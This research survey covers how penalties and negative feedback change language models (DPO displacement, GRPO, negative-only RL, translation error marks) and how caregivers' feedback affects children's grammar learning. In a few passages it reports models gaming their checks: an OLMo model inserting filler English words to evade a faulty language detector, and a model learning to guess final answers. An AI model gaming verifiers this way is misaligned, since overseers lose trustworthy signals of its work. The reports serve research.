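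Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt and single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After brief fine-tuning on the preferred token, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. The preferred token lost probability for every model and pair of tokens they report:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
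|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

The second figure is the lowest point during training. The large change in the first row is harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. In the other rows, where the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

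The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and preferred refusals to non-refusals. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Penalising one refusal in favour of another with DPO made the models more likely to comply. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and the rates on held-out requests fell similarly.

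Razin and colleagues trace this to the way a network computes logits. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and has another list for each token. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists. In a simplified example, each list is a single number, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training can increase the hidden number. An increase of 1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. This happens because the change follows the difference between the numbers for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one from the other cancels what they have in common and leaves +1, which is in the direction of "Yes".

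For longer answers, the theory yields a score for how much displacement a training pair is likely to cause. If *H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and the rejected answer, the score is

*H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − ‖*H*⁺‖²

and it is higher when the model represents the two answers similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the groups with higher scores showed more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it, so the relevant similarity is in the model's internal representation and not in the wording. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) prevented the drop. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

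### Does squeezing explain displacement?

Ren and Sutherland attributed the drop in preferred answers' probability to squeezing. Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't fully explain it. In the simple linear model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, the hidden embedding is fixed, and DPO's upward push on a preferred token always outweighs the penalty's effect. The three-token arithmetic gives the same result, since under DPO the log-probability of the preferred token grows at a rate proportional to 1 − *p*⁺ + *p*⁻, which is never negative. The preferred token can lose probability only if the hidden embedding also changes.

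This objection seems right, but its scope is narrow. Ren and Sutherland say that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act on a full network, and they consider the two papers' conclusions compatible. Squeezing explains well why probability collects on the top-ranked tokens, while shared representations explain why the preferred answer can also lose probability and why an answer with the opposite meaning can gain it.

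Kim and colleagues provide some independent support for the role of similarity. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, although it was not in the data. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the preferred answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to updates for one answer also changing the probabilities of others with related meanings.

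### The same problem in group-based reinforcement learning

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, penalises answers that the model has just produced. The model rarely gives such answers a very low probability, which should limit squeezing. The similarity between right and wrong answers is still a problem, because both come from the same model and often share most of their steps.

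Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested how penalizing wrong answers affects the probability of right ones, using mathematics problems and models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers per question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update, measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed, and then reset the model. On some questions, the right answers barely gained or even became less likely. When they repeated the test without the penalties, the gains were several times larger for many of these questions.

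The wrong answers to the affected questions were often nearly right. One reached the correct result but put it in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, so it also lowers the probability of the correct steps that the answer shares with right ones. The penalty is heavier on questions that the model usually gets right. If seven of the eight answers are right, the penalty on the wrong one is seven times as strong as the reward on each right one.

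Deng and colleagues propose weakening the penalty on tokens where it most harms the right answers, and this improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Removing the penalties entirely did not improve results. In one comparison, a model trained only on its right answers scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. Wrong answers evidently carry useful information, and experiments that train reasoning models only on wrong answers test this more strictly.

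### Weaker penalties on answers that are already unlikely

If penalising rare answers does the most damage, one remedy is to make those answers more likely before penalising them. Ren and Sutherland did this by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO. This teaches the model answers that DPO then trains it to avoid, and at first the model was slightly worse than one prepared in the usual way. But after four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to the other model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

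Another remedy is to stop pushing. DPO already weakens its updates as the gap between two answers grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, finds this damping often insufficient for rejected answers that are already easy to rule out. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, add a gate that depends on the rejected answer's current probability:

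*g* = σ(α[*s* − τ])

Here *s* is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, τ is a threshold and α sets how sharply the gate closes as *s* falls past τ. The gate multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss. With the paper's settings (τ = 0.10, α = 50), it is almost fully open at *s* = 0.20, half open at 0.10 and nearly closed at zero. Unlike the weight in negative preference optimisation, the gate also closes for answers that were unlikely from the start.

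On a model with 410 million parameters, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred answers by 11.9 on average, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.6. With the gate, the preferred answers rose by 1.2 and the unrelated ones fell by only 1.4. The rejected answers fell by about 7.3, compared with 26.4 under ordinary DPO, so the gate suppressed unwanted answers less but also did much less damage elsewhere. In the same test, Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not help the preferred answers, which fell by 12.2. That fits the objection by Razin and colleagues, since a method can reduce squeezing without preventing displacement.

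### Predicting where the probability goes

A penalty alone lowers the probability of one output, and the model's existing probabilities and representations largely determine which outputs become more likely instead. Penalties should therefore work best on errors where the right answer is already the second most likely output. For example, a penalty on "goed" should work well if the model gives "went" a similar probability. If "wented" is the second most likely output, the penalty will mostly produce "wented", and further training on the same penalty will reinforce it.

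Developers could check this in advance by blocking the wrong output during generation and seeing what the model writes instead. Blocking a token and rescaling the rest gives exactly the distribution that targeted negative training aims for. For other objectives, this check would be only a rough forecast, because training also changes the hidden embeddings. The "No" and "Never" experiments show that those changes can favour an answer that was not the runner-up.

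The same reasoning may explain why the small model that He and colleagues trained not to cheat hardly ever chose the right answer afterwards on questions with a hint. The penalty did not favour the right option over the remaining wrong ones.

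## Training experiments that penalise wrong answers

Penalties alone should make a model more accurate wherever its next-best answers are good, if most of the probability taken from a wrong answer goes to them. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by separating rewards for correct answers from penalties for wrong ones.

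### Training on wrong answers only

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a verifier marked each one right or wrong. The researchers trained one copy of the model only to make its right answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely.

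The results use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it, researchers generate *n* answers to each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and average this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@*k* for a large *k* shows how many of the problems the model can solve at least once in many attempts. A model that solves each problem half of the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@*k* of 50% for every *k*.

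The table gives percentages for the MATH test problems and for two smaller competitions.

| Trained on | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
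| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their usual weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Penalising wrong answers alone cut the error rate of single attempts on MATH from 36.8% to 24.3%, almost as much as training on both right and wrong answers. Training on right answers alone did nearly as well on single attempts, but after 256 attempts that model solved fewer problems than the original model. It had concentrated its probability on the solutions it found early and lost others. The differences on AIME are smaller than they look, because the competition has only 30 problems and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

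A second model, Qwen3-4B, can either reason at length before answering or answer more directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Penalties raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, about what it already scored in the long-reasoning mode (94.5%), whereas training on right answers gave no improvement. The researchers conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge rather than introduce entirely new behaviour. The Qwen3-4B result is good evidence for this, since the model could already score about as high before the training.

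Penalties on a model's own answers are also partly self-limiting, because a mistake is penalised only as often as the model makes it, and no longer penalised once the model stops making it. Performance still fell noticeably when Zhu and colleagues continued penalty-only training for hundreds of steps. A small reward for right answers prevented the decline.

### Disagreement over penalties alone

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, with a different set of mathematics problems and 300 training steps. Like Zhu and colleagues, they found that rewards quickly made the models' outputs more uniform, while penalties kept them varied. Rewards also quickly made the outputs shorter, and penalties made them longer. Models trained on wrong answers improved more slowly on the training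 problems than models trained on right ones, but did better on problems held back for validation.

Tang and colleagues disagree that penalties are enough. On the same specialised mathematics model, penalty-only training improved results, but less than training on both right and wrong answers. A general model, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. They attribute this to penalties that kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. A third model, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, got worse. Rewards alone also failed on the last two models. Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, learned to guess the final answer without working it out.

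Training length may explain some of this disagreement, as Zhu and colleagues also saw a decline in long runs. The starting model probably explains the rest. The specialised model had been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning before the experiment, so its alternatives to a wrong step were more often good.

The two groups agree more on how to combine rewards and penalties. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results when penalties had twice the weight of rewards. They also tested the mixture that Zhu and colleagues recommend, which gives penalties ten times the weight of rewards. It beat a strong standard method on all three models, but only by about one percentage point, which is close to the measurement uncertainty.

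### Checks that can reject but not certify

The verifiers in these experiments had the solution to every problem. For many tasks no such verifier exists, although a cheaper check can still catch some failures. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, for instance, but one that passes may only have avoided the inputs that would break it. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call such checks one-sided and measured how one-sided they are. These are the figures for answers from Qwen3-4B before training:

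| Benchmark | Check | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Format and basic constraints | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors in its own answer | 46.3% | 12.5% |

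Rejections were always correct on the first four benchmarks, because the checks test only conditions that any correct answer must meet. On OlympiadBench, 95.8% of rejections were correct. Acceptances were much less reliable. On CodeContests, training used about two tests per problem, while the full evaluation used twelve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every answer that passes the check, including wrong ones. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) penalises rejected answers and never rewards accepted ones. It uses the penalty from negative preference optimisation, which weakens as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. NOPO multiplies this penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed the check. If 4 of 16 answers passed, each rejected answer receives a quarter of the full penalty. If none passed, NOPO ignores the group, on the grounds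 that nothing in it indicates which answers should become more likely instead.

That rule avoids blind changes, but with NOPO, as with GRPO, the model learns least about its most persistent errors. If a model fails a check on 99% of attempts, there is about an 85% chance that all 16 answers fail, in which case training does not change the model.

Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO and with the weighted mixture from Zhu and colleagues. Each cell below gives the pass@16 percentages for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in that order.

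| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Weighted mixture | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 13.6 / 16.1 | 15.9 / 17.0 | 18.6 / 18.5 | 19.5 / 20.0 |
| CodeContests | 41.2 / 43.1 | 43.8 / 49.6 | 47.6 / 50.4 | 50.5 / 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.4 / 34.9 | 36.2 / 37.1 | 38.5 / 41.1 | 39.6 / 42.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 71.3 / 56.3 | 74.4 / 60.6 | 75.0 / 59.4 | 79.4 / 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.8 / 74.4 | 74.4 / 77.0 | 73.7 / 74.7 | 75.3 / 76.5 |
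| Average | 46.9 / 44.9 | 48.9 / 48.3 | 50.7 / 48.8 | 52.9 / 52.1 |

NOPO had its smallest advantage on OlympiadBench, where the check caught few errors and so supplied few penalties.

The table reports results on the same problems the models trained on, though training used weaker checks, so the transfer results are better evidence. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests and tested it on three unseen code benchmarks. NOPO raised the average pass@16 from 23.7% to 29.5%, with the largest gain on CodeForces (22.9% to 32.1%), while GRPO left the average at 23.3%. Training on LiveCodeBench gave similar results, with averages of 31.9% for NOPO, 24.9% for GRPO and 25.9% for the original model. Much of this benefit comes from penalising wrong answers in general. When the model was trained on TACO, plain penalties raised the average on unseen benchmarks from about 32.8% to 38.7%, and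 NOPO raised it to 41.4%.

However, pass@16 does not measure how often the model is wrong. On single attempts at CodeContests, NOPO improved accuracy only from 25.0% to 26.9%, while GRPO reached 37.2%. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO lowered single-attempt accuracy slightly, from 26.0% to 25.3%. The penalties made the model's attempts more varied, so at least one of sixteen was more likely to succeed, but each attempt was about as likely to be wrong as before. This differs from the result on MATH. The amount of training may be part of the reason, since Xu and colleagues used 16 problems per step and Zhu and colleagues used 1,024.

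Xu and colleagues also argue that NOPO expands what a model can do, contrary to the view that penalties only refine existing knowledge. On CodeContests, the trained model solved 40 problems that the original had failed in 512 attempts, and failed only 2 that the original had solved. But it had trained on those problems, and 512 failures do not prove that the original was unable to solve them. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 512 attempts about 60% of the time.

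NOPO depends on rejections being correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examined the effect of systematic verifier errors. In one test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to evade the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models improved at the task only after finding a way around the faulty rule.

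### Which wrong answers teach most

Wrong answers can be useful in training even without a penalty. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and a second copy to favour incorrect ones. To answer a new question, they subtracted each option's log-likelihood under the second copy from its log-likelihood under the first, and chose the option with the highest result.

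The original Mistral-7B scored 60.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Training on correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and subtracting the second copy's scores raised it to 81.2%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right ending for a passage, the three figures were 83.2%, 84.7% and 96.3%. Accuracy on ARC jumped by nearly 15 points when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128, whereas doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The right answers were almost unnecessary, since subtracting the second copy's scores from those of the untrained model worked about as well.

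Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a plausible option from the same question, such as "salt water", helped most. Wrong answers to other science questions helped less. Endings from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano", helped least but still brought accuracy to about 70%. Plausible wrong answers probably helped most because training on correct answers had hardly lowered their likelihood. The second copy learned to identify them, but it also rated correct answers lower, although it had seen none during this training.

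A few hundred wrong answers cannot contain much of the science in the test, so Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found. But part of the gain may come from subtracting one score from another, which cancels features that make an answer likely whatever the question, such as common wording. That would explain why even irrelevant endings helped. The experiment also tests only whether a model can recognise an error. The two-copy system can't easily generate text, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model would stop writing the wrong answers.

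### The problem of credit assignment

Penalising a whole answer doesn't show which part was wrong. In the earlier multiplication of 17 by 6, for instance, the only error was "7 × 6 = 48". The problem of finding which part of an output caused the penalty is called credit assignment. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) notes that standard methods such as GRPO avoid this problem by giving every token the same credit, whatever it contributed.

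This can still work if the model makes many different attempts. The step "10 × 6 = 60" appears in both right and wrong answers, so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel, while "7 × 6 = 48" appears almost only in wrong answers and steadily loses probability. Penalty-only training has no rewards to offset the penalties on correct steps, so it relies on the fact that a penalty barely changes the probability of a token the model is nearly certain of. This protects ordinary grammar and routine steps, but not a correct step the model is unsure about.

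Comparing attempts is least informative when they all contain the same mistake. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for 94% of the problems, attempts that reached the same wrong answer were more likely to share a basic logical error than attempts that reached different wrong answers. Reinforcement learning was also more likely to improve results on problems where the model's initial wrong answers were diverse. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that right-or-wrong verdicts are poorly suited to correcting the errors a model makes most consistently.

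### Marked errors and written explanations

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) tried a more informative signal in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. They used machine translations in which professional translators had marked each error and its severity. The data contained about 28,000 translations from English to German, with 11% of the text marked, and about 31,000 from Chinese to English, with 14% marked.

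Even a marked passage contains innocent tokens. Suppose a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where it should have "a blessing in adversity", and the model splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". The mistake is to write "dis". Once that is on the page, "guise" is the natural continuation. The method therefore applies the unlikelihood penalty to the probability of the whole marked passage:

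loss = −*w* log(1 − *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the passage's tokens and *w* reflects severity, from 0.1 for minor punctuation to 5 for a major error. The model can reduce this loss by lowering whichever token probabilities are easiest to change. It is trained to imitate the text before the first error, but training excludes unmarked text after that error because it continues a sentence that is already wrong.

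For English to German, training directly on the marks lowered an automatic error score (lower is better) from 4.20 to 2.94. Training the model to imitate the same translations without the marks lowered it to 3.57, and DPO, which used the marks only to decide which of two translations was better overall, lowered it to 3.79. For Chinese to English, training directly on the marks did no better than DPO on this score (4.09 against 4.07), but it did much better on a second automatic measure.

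The penalty itself accounts for a modest part of the German result. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues added the components of their method one at a time. Leaving the marked errors out of the imitation lowered the score from 3.57 to 3.49, then penalising them lowered it to 3.33, and finally ignoring the text after the first error lowered it to 2.94. About three quarters of the gain over plain imitation came from not copying the marked errors or the text after the first one. The choice of penalty also mattered, since replacing unlikelihood with the bare penalty gave 3.48.

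Written explanations contain still more information. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) asked people to explain what was wrong with programs written by CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an early code model, and how to fix them. One person wrote that a program added up every element of a list instead of every other one, and suggested a different way of selecting the elements. A second model used the comments to repair the programs. Chen and colleagues kept the 78 repaired programs that passed all the tests and trained the original model on them.

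The model's pass@1 on new beginner-level tasks rose from 26% to 36%. Training on the benchmark's reference solutions to the same problems lowered it to 22%, and training on repairs written by people raised it to 33%. The comments were informative, since before any training the model repaired 13.8% of programs in ten attempts with the right comment and 4.0% with a comment about another program. But the final model never saw the comments or the faulty programs, and nothing penalised its old mistakes. It learned by imitating correct programs, which Chen and colleagues suggest were easier to learn from than the reference solutions because they resembled what the model already wrote.

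A newer approach uses explanations to assign credit directly. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let a model write a program, put the resulting error message into its prompt, and had the same model re-score the program it had just written. The credit for each token is

log [*p*(token, given the feedback) / *p*(token, without the feedback)]

The value is negative where the feedback makes a token look like a mistake and close to zero elsewhere. In their illustration, a model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Only a few tokens in the function get clearly negative values. Training then moves the model towards the probabilities it produces when given the feedback, so that it no longer needs the feedback. Song and colleagues pursue the same goal by training a model to produce its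 corrected second attempt in response to the original prompt.

On competitive programming problems, the method of Hübotter and colleagues reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and needed a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final score. Not all of this gain comes from error messages, because the prompt also included a successful solution when one of the model's attempts had solved the problem. On science and tool-use tasks with no written feedback, successful attempts alone gave the method an advantage (70.2% against 66.6%), though GRPO finished ahead on the biology questions.

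### Studies that track particular errors

Nearly all of these experiments measure overall accuracy, which can improve even if the model makes one particular mistake as often as before or replaces it with another. A few studies sort errors into types before and after reinforcement learning, usually using another language model.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the number of wrong attempts from 1,378 to 480. Factual errors per wrong attempt fell from 0.59 to 0.37, so the total fell from roughly 810 to 180. Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no penalties, also reduced factual errors more than other kinds of error, so the pattern can't be attributed to negative feedback. By contrast, *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that, on probability problems, reinforcement learning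 was generally better than supervised fine-tuning at reducing copying errors, arithmetic errors and, above all, errors in deriving formulas.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that errors of planning and strategy fell more than other errors, such as miscalculation, which did not fall at all in one model. Poor credit assignment would produce this pattern, because a bad plan ruins almost every attempt that follows it, while an arithmetic slip is one step among many. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

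All four studies used rewards as well as penalties, and their categories are broad. "Arithmetic error" covers thousands of distinct mistakes, some of which may have survived. Studies of named faults address the question more directly. In their experiments on hallucinations, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi found that removing flawed examples from the training data changed behaviour well beyond the intended target, because it also discarded the acceptable text around each flaw. He and colleagues also tracked one named fault in their cheating experiment, and they detected the loss of right answers only because they counted those too.

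## Experiments on feedback about form and feedback about meaning

Most of the penalties in those experiments were for answers with incorrect content. Psychologists studied how feedback on content differs from feedback on form long before anyone trained a language model, because young children seem to get many reactions to what they say and few to how they say it.

### What parents respond to

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' explicit approval or disapproval did not depend on whether a child's sentence was well formed. Parents seemed to react to its content. *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, 1984) found the same in 40 mother-child pairs, ten from each of four age groups between two and five.

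Suppose a child points at a lion and says "He a lion". The sentence is true but lacks a verb, and most parents will approve. If the child says "He is a tiger", the grammar is fine, but the parent will probably object. A child who took these reactions as feedback on grammar would learn the wrong lesson both times. This matters if children need to find out which sentences are ungrammatical, as some readings of Gold's theorem suggest.

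Later researchers looked for information about grammar elsewhere in the conversation. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues noticed that mothers repeated two-year-olds' ungrammatical sentences more often than their grammatical ones, but left open whether children could use this cue. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied reformulations, in which an adult restates what the child seems to have meant in the conventional form ("Yes, he is a lion"). They followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults restated faulty sentences significantly more often than they repeated correct ones, at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax.

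Chouinard and Clark argue that because a reformulation keeps the meaning of the child's sentence, any difference between the two sentences shows the child where the error is and what should replace it. The children were evidently listening, since they repeated corrected words in their next turn and objected when an adult had misunderstood them.

### How noisy the signal is

In *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, Marcus (1993) argued that children could learn little from such cues. Most of them are "noisy feedback", responses that are more common after one kind of sentence than after another. Marcus calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. No kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. Some of it may also be an artefact of how researchers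 sort parents' replies. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so their exact repetitions will follow more grammatical sentences than ungrammatical ones even if parents ignore the child's grammar. Marcus concluded that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning errors.

Later data give a rough check on the figure of 85. Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky (2022), in *Of mouses and mans*, searched CHILDES, a large database of transcribed conversations with children, for irregular plurals such as "mice" and "teeth". They found 2,394 uses by 223 children, and 8% were errors such as "mouses". Parents repeated 34.1% of the correct plurals and 16.1% of the wrong ones. Suppose a learner knows these two rates and begins with even odds that "mouses" is wrong. Each time the learner says it, the parent's reaction moves the log-odds towards "wrong" by an average of

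0.161 ln(0.161/0.341) + 0.839 ln(0.839/0.659) ≈ 0.082

To reach odds of 99 to 1, the learner needs ln 99 / 0.082, or about 56 repetitions. That is fewer than 85 but still a lot for one word.

Reformulations look far more useful. Parents reformulated 27.3% of the wrong plurals and none of the correct ones, so a single reformulation would be enough to identify an error. A child who makes the mistake five times has an 80% chance of hearing at least one reformulation, and a child who makes it ten times has a 96% chance. A single rejection by the one-sided checks on computer code was also enough to identify an error.

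But the objection about artefacts applies here too. Waller and colleagues counted a reformulation whenever the parent used a different form of the plural from the child's, and a parent can hardly replace "mice" with another form, because adults don't say "mouses". The perfect record of reformulations may therefore show only that adults speak correctly. A child who hears "mice" learns that it means more than one mouse, whether or not the child has just said "mouses". A reformulation adds timing, because the child hears the right form just after saying the wrong one, while still thinking of the same thing.

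### Whether the timing helps

Saxton, Backley and Gallaway (*Negative input for grammatical errors*, 2005) recorded two-hour conversations with 12 children, aged two on average, and recorded them again 12 weeks later. Corrections were associated with later improvement in three of the 13 categories of grammatical error they examined, whereas hearing the right form without a preceding error had no detectable effect. This is some evidence of a lasting benefit, but the sample was small. Also, because corrections follow errors, the children who received the most corrections probably had the most room to improve.

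*Of Mouses and Mans* (Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari, 2024) describes a 1997 experiment in which Saxton taught children invented irregular verbs, such as "pell" with the past tense "pold". Children learned better when they tried the past tense before hearing the correct form than when they heard the correct form first and repeated it. A follow-up found the same result over five weeks.

Those children knew they were there to learn words. Waller and colleagues tested children who were busy with something else, as in ordinary conversation. In one of the experiments they reported in 2022, 59 three- and four-year-olds helped to repair a "dream machine" by counting and naming pictured objects. Children who heard the right plural before speaking made fewer errors afterwards. Children who spoke first and then heard a reformulation did not reliably improve, but the difference between the two groups was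 not significant. In an easier game without the counting, children improved under both conditions, and reformulations helped no more than hearing the right form in advance. The 2024 report, based on experiments with 56 and 99 children, reaches the same conclusion.

The transcripts also support this, since children were about twice as likely to repeat their error as to adopt the correction after a reformulation. One likely reason is that a reformulation such as "Yes, he is a lion" sounds like agreement, and it does agree with the child's meaning. Corrections of form seem to work best when the learner recognises them as corrections.

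### Caregivers' reactions as rewards

Researchers can't assign children to different kinds of feedback for years at a time, but they can do this with language models. These experiments build on *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023), which found in a large set of transcripts that caregivers are more likely to acknowledge an utterance if it is grammatical and more likely to ask for clarification if it isn't. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk".

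In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) tested whether clarification requests could improve a model's grammar. They trained language models on speech addressed to children and then fine-tuned them by reinforcement learning, with a reward model that imitated caregivers' feedback. The fine-tuned models produced more grammatical utterances than models trained only on the text, but their scores on difficult tests of grammatical knowledge did not improve.

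In September 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the method to four kinds of feedback. Their learner was a version of GPT-2 with only two layers, trained on 0.1, 1 or 10 million words that adults had said to children. For each kind of feedback, they labelled caregivers' replies in CHILDES automatically and trained a reward model to predict the label from the child's utterance alone. The learner then produced utterances of its own and received the predicted reaction as its reward. The four kinds were:

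- communicative feedback, in which acknowledgements such as "okay" count as positive and clarification requests such as "huh?" as negative
- structural alignment, or how far the caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure
- semantic contingency, or how close the caregiver's reply is in meaning to what the child said
- affective feedback, or how warm and approving the reply is.

The table shows how much each reward changed the probability that a generated utterance was grammatical, according to a classifier built for children's conversations. The estimates adjust for utterance length and the number of invented words. Results for the models trained on 0.1 million words were too erratic to include.

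| Reward | Trained on 1 million words | Trained on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Communicative feedback, both kinds | +0.033 | +0.024 |
| Clarification requests only | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgements only | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

The effects of acknowledgements, and of the two communicative signals together at 10 million words, were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Structural alignment helped most, adding six to eight grammatical utterances per hundred. Liu and colleagues explain that caregivers are competent speakers, so they tend to reuse the well-formed parts of a child's sentence whether or not they intend to teach.

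Rewarding closeness in meaning made the models markedly less grammatical. Liu and colleagues suggest that reformulations are responsible, because an adult who restates a faulty sentence keeps its meaning, and the faulty sentence then earns a high score. The way they calculated the two scores shows how this could happen. For structure, they listed every pair of neighbouring parts of speech in the child's utterance (the set *C*) and in the adult's reply (*A*), and computed

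alignment = |*C* ∩ *A*| / max(|*C*|, |*A*|)

The model trained on closeness in meaning produced ungrammatical sentences such as "he a lion". Suppose a child says this and an adult replies, "Yes, he is a lion." The child's sentence has two pairs, pronoun–article and article–noun. The reply has four, of which only article–noun matches, so the score is 1/4. If the child had said "He is a lion", three of the reply's four pairs would have matched, for a score of 3/4. The score for meaning is based on a comparison of numerical summaries of the two sentences, and would probably be high in both cases because the reply means the same as either version. If adults restate errors more often than they repeat correct sentences, as Chouinard and Clark found, errors will tend to score higher for meaning than correct sentences.

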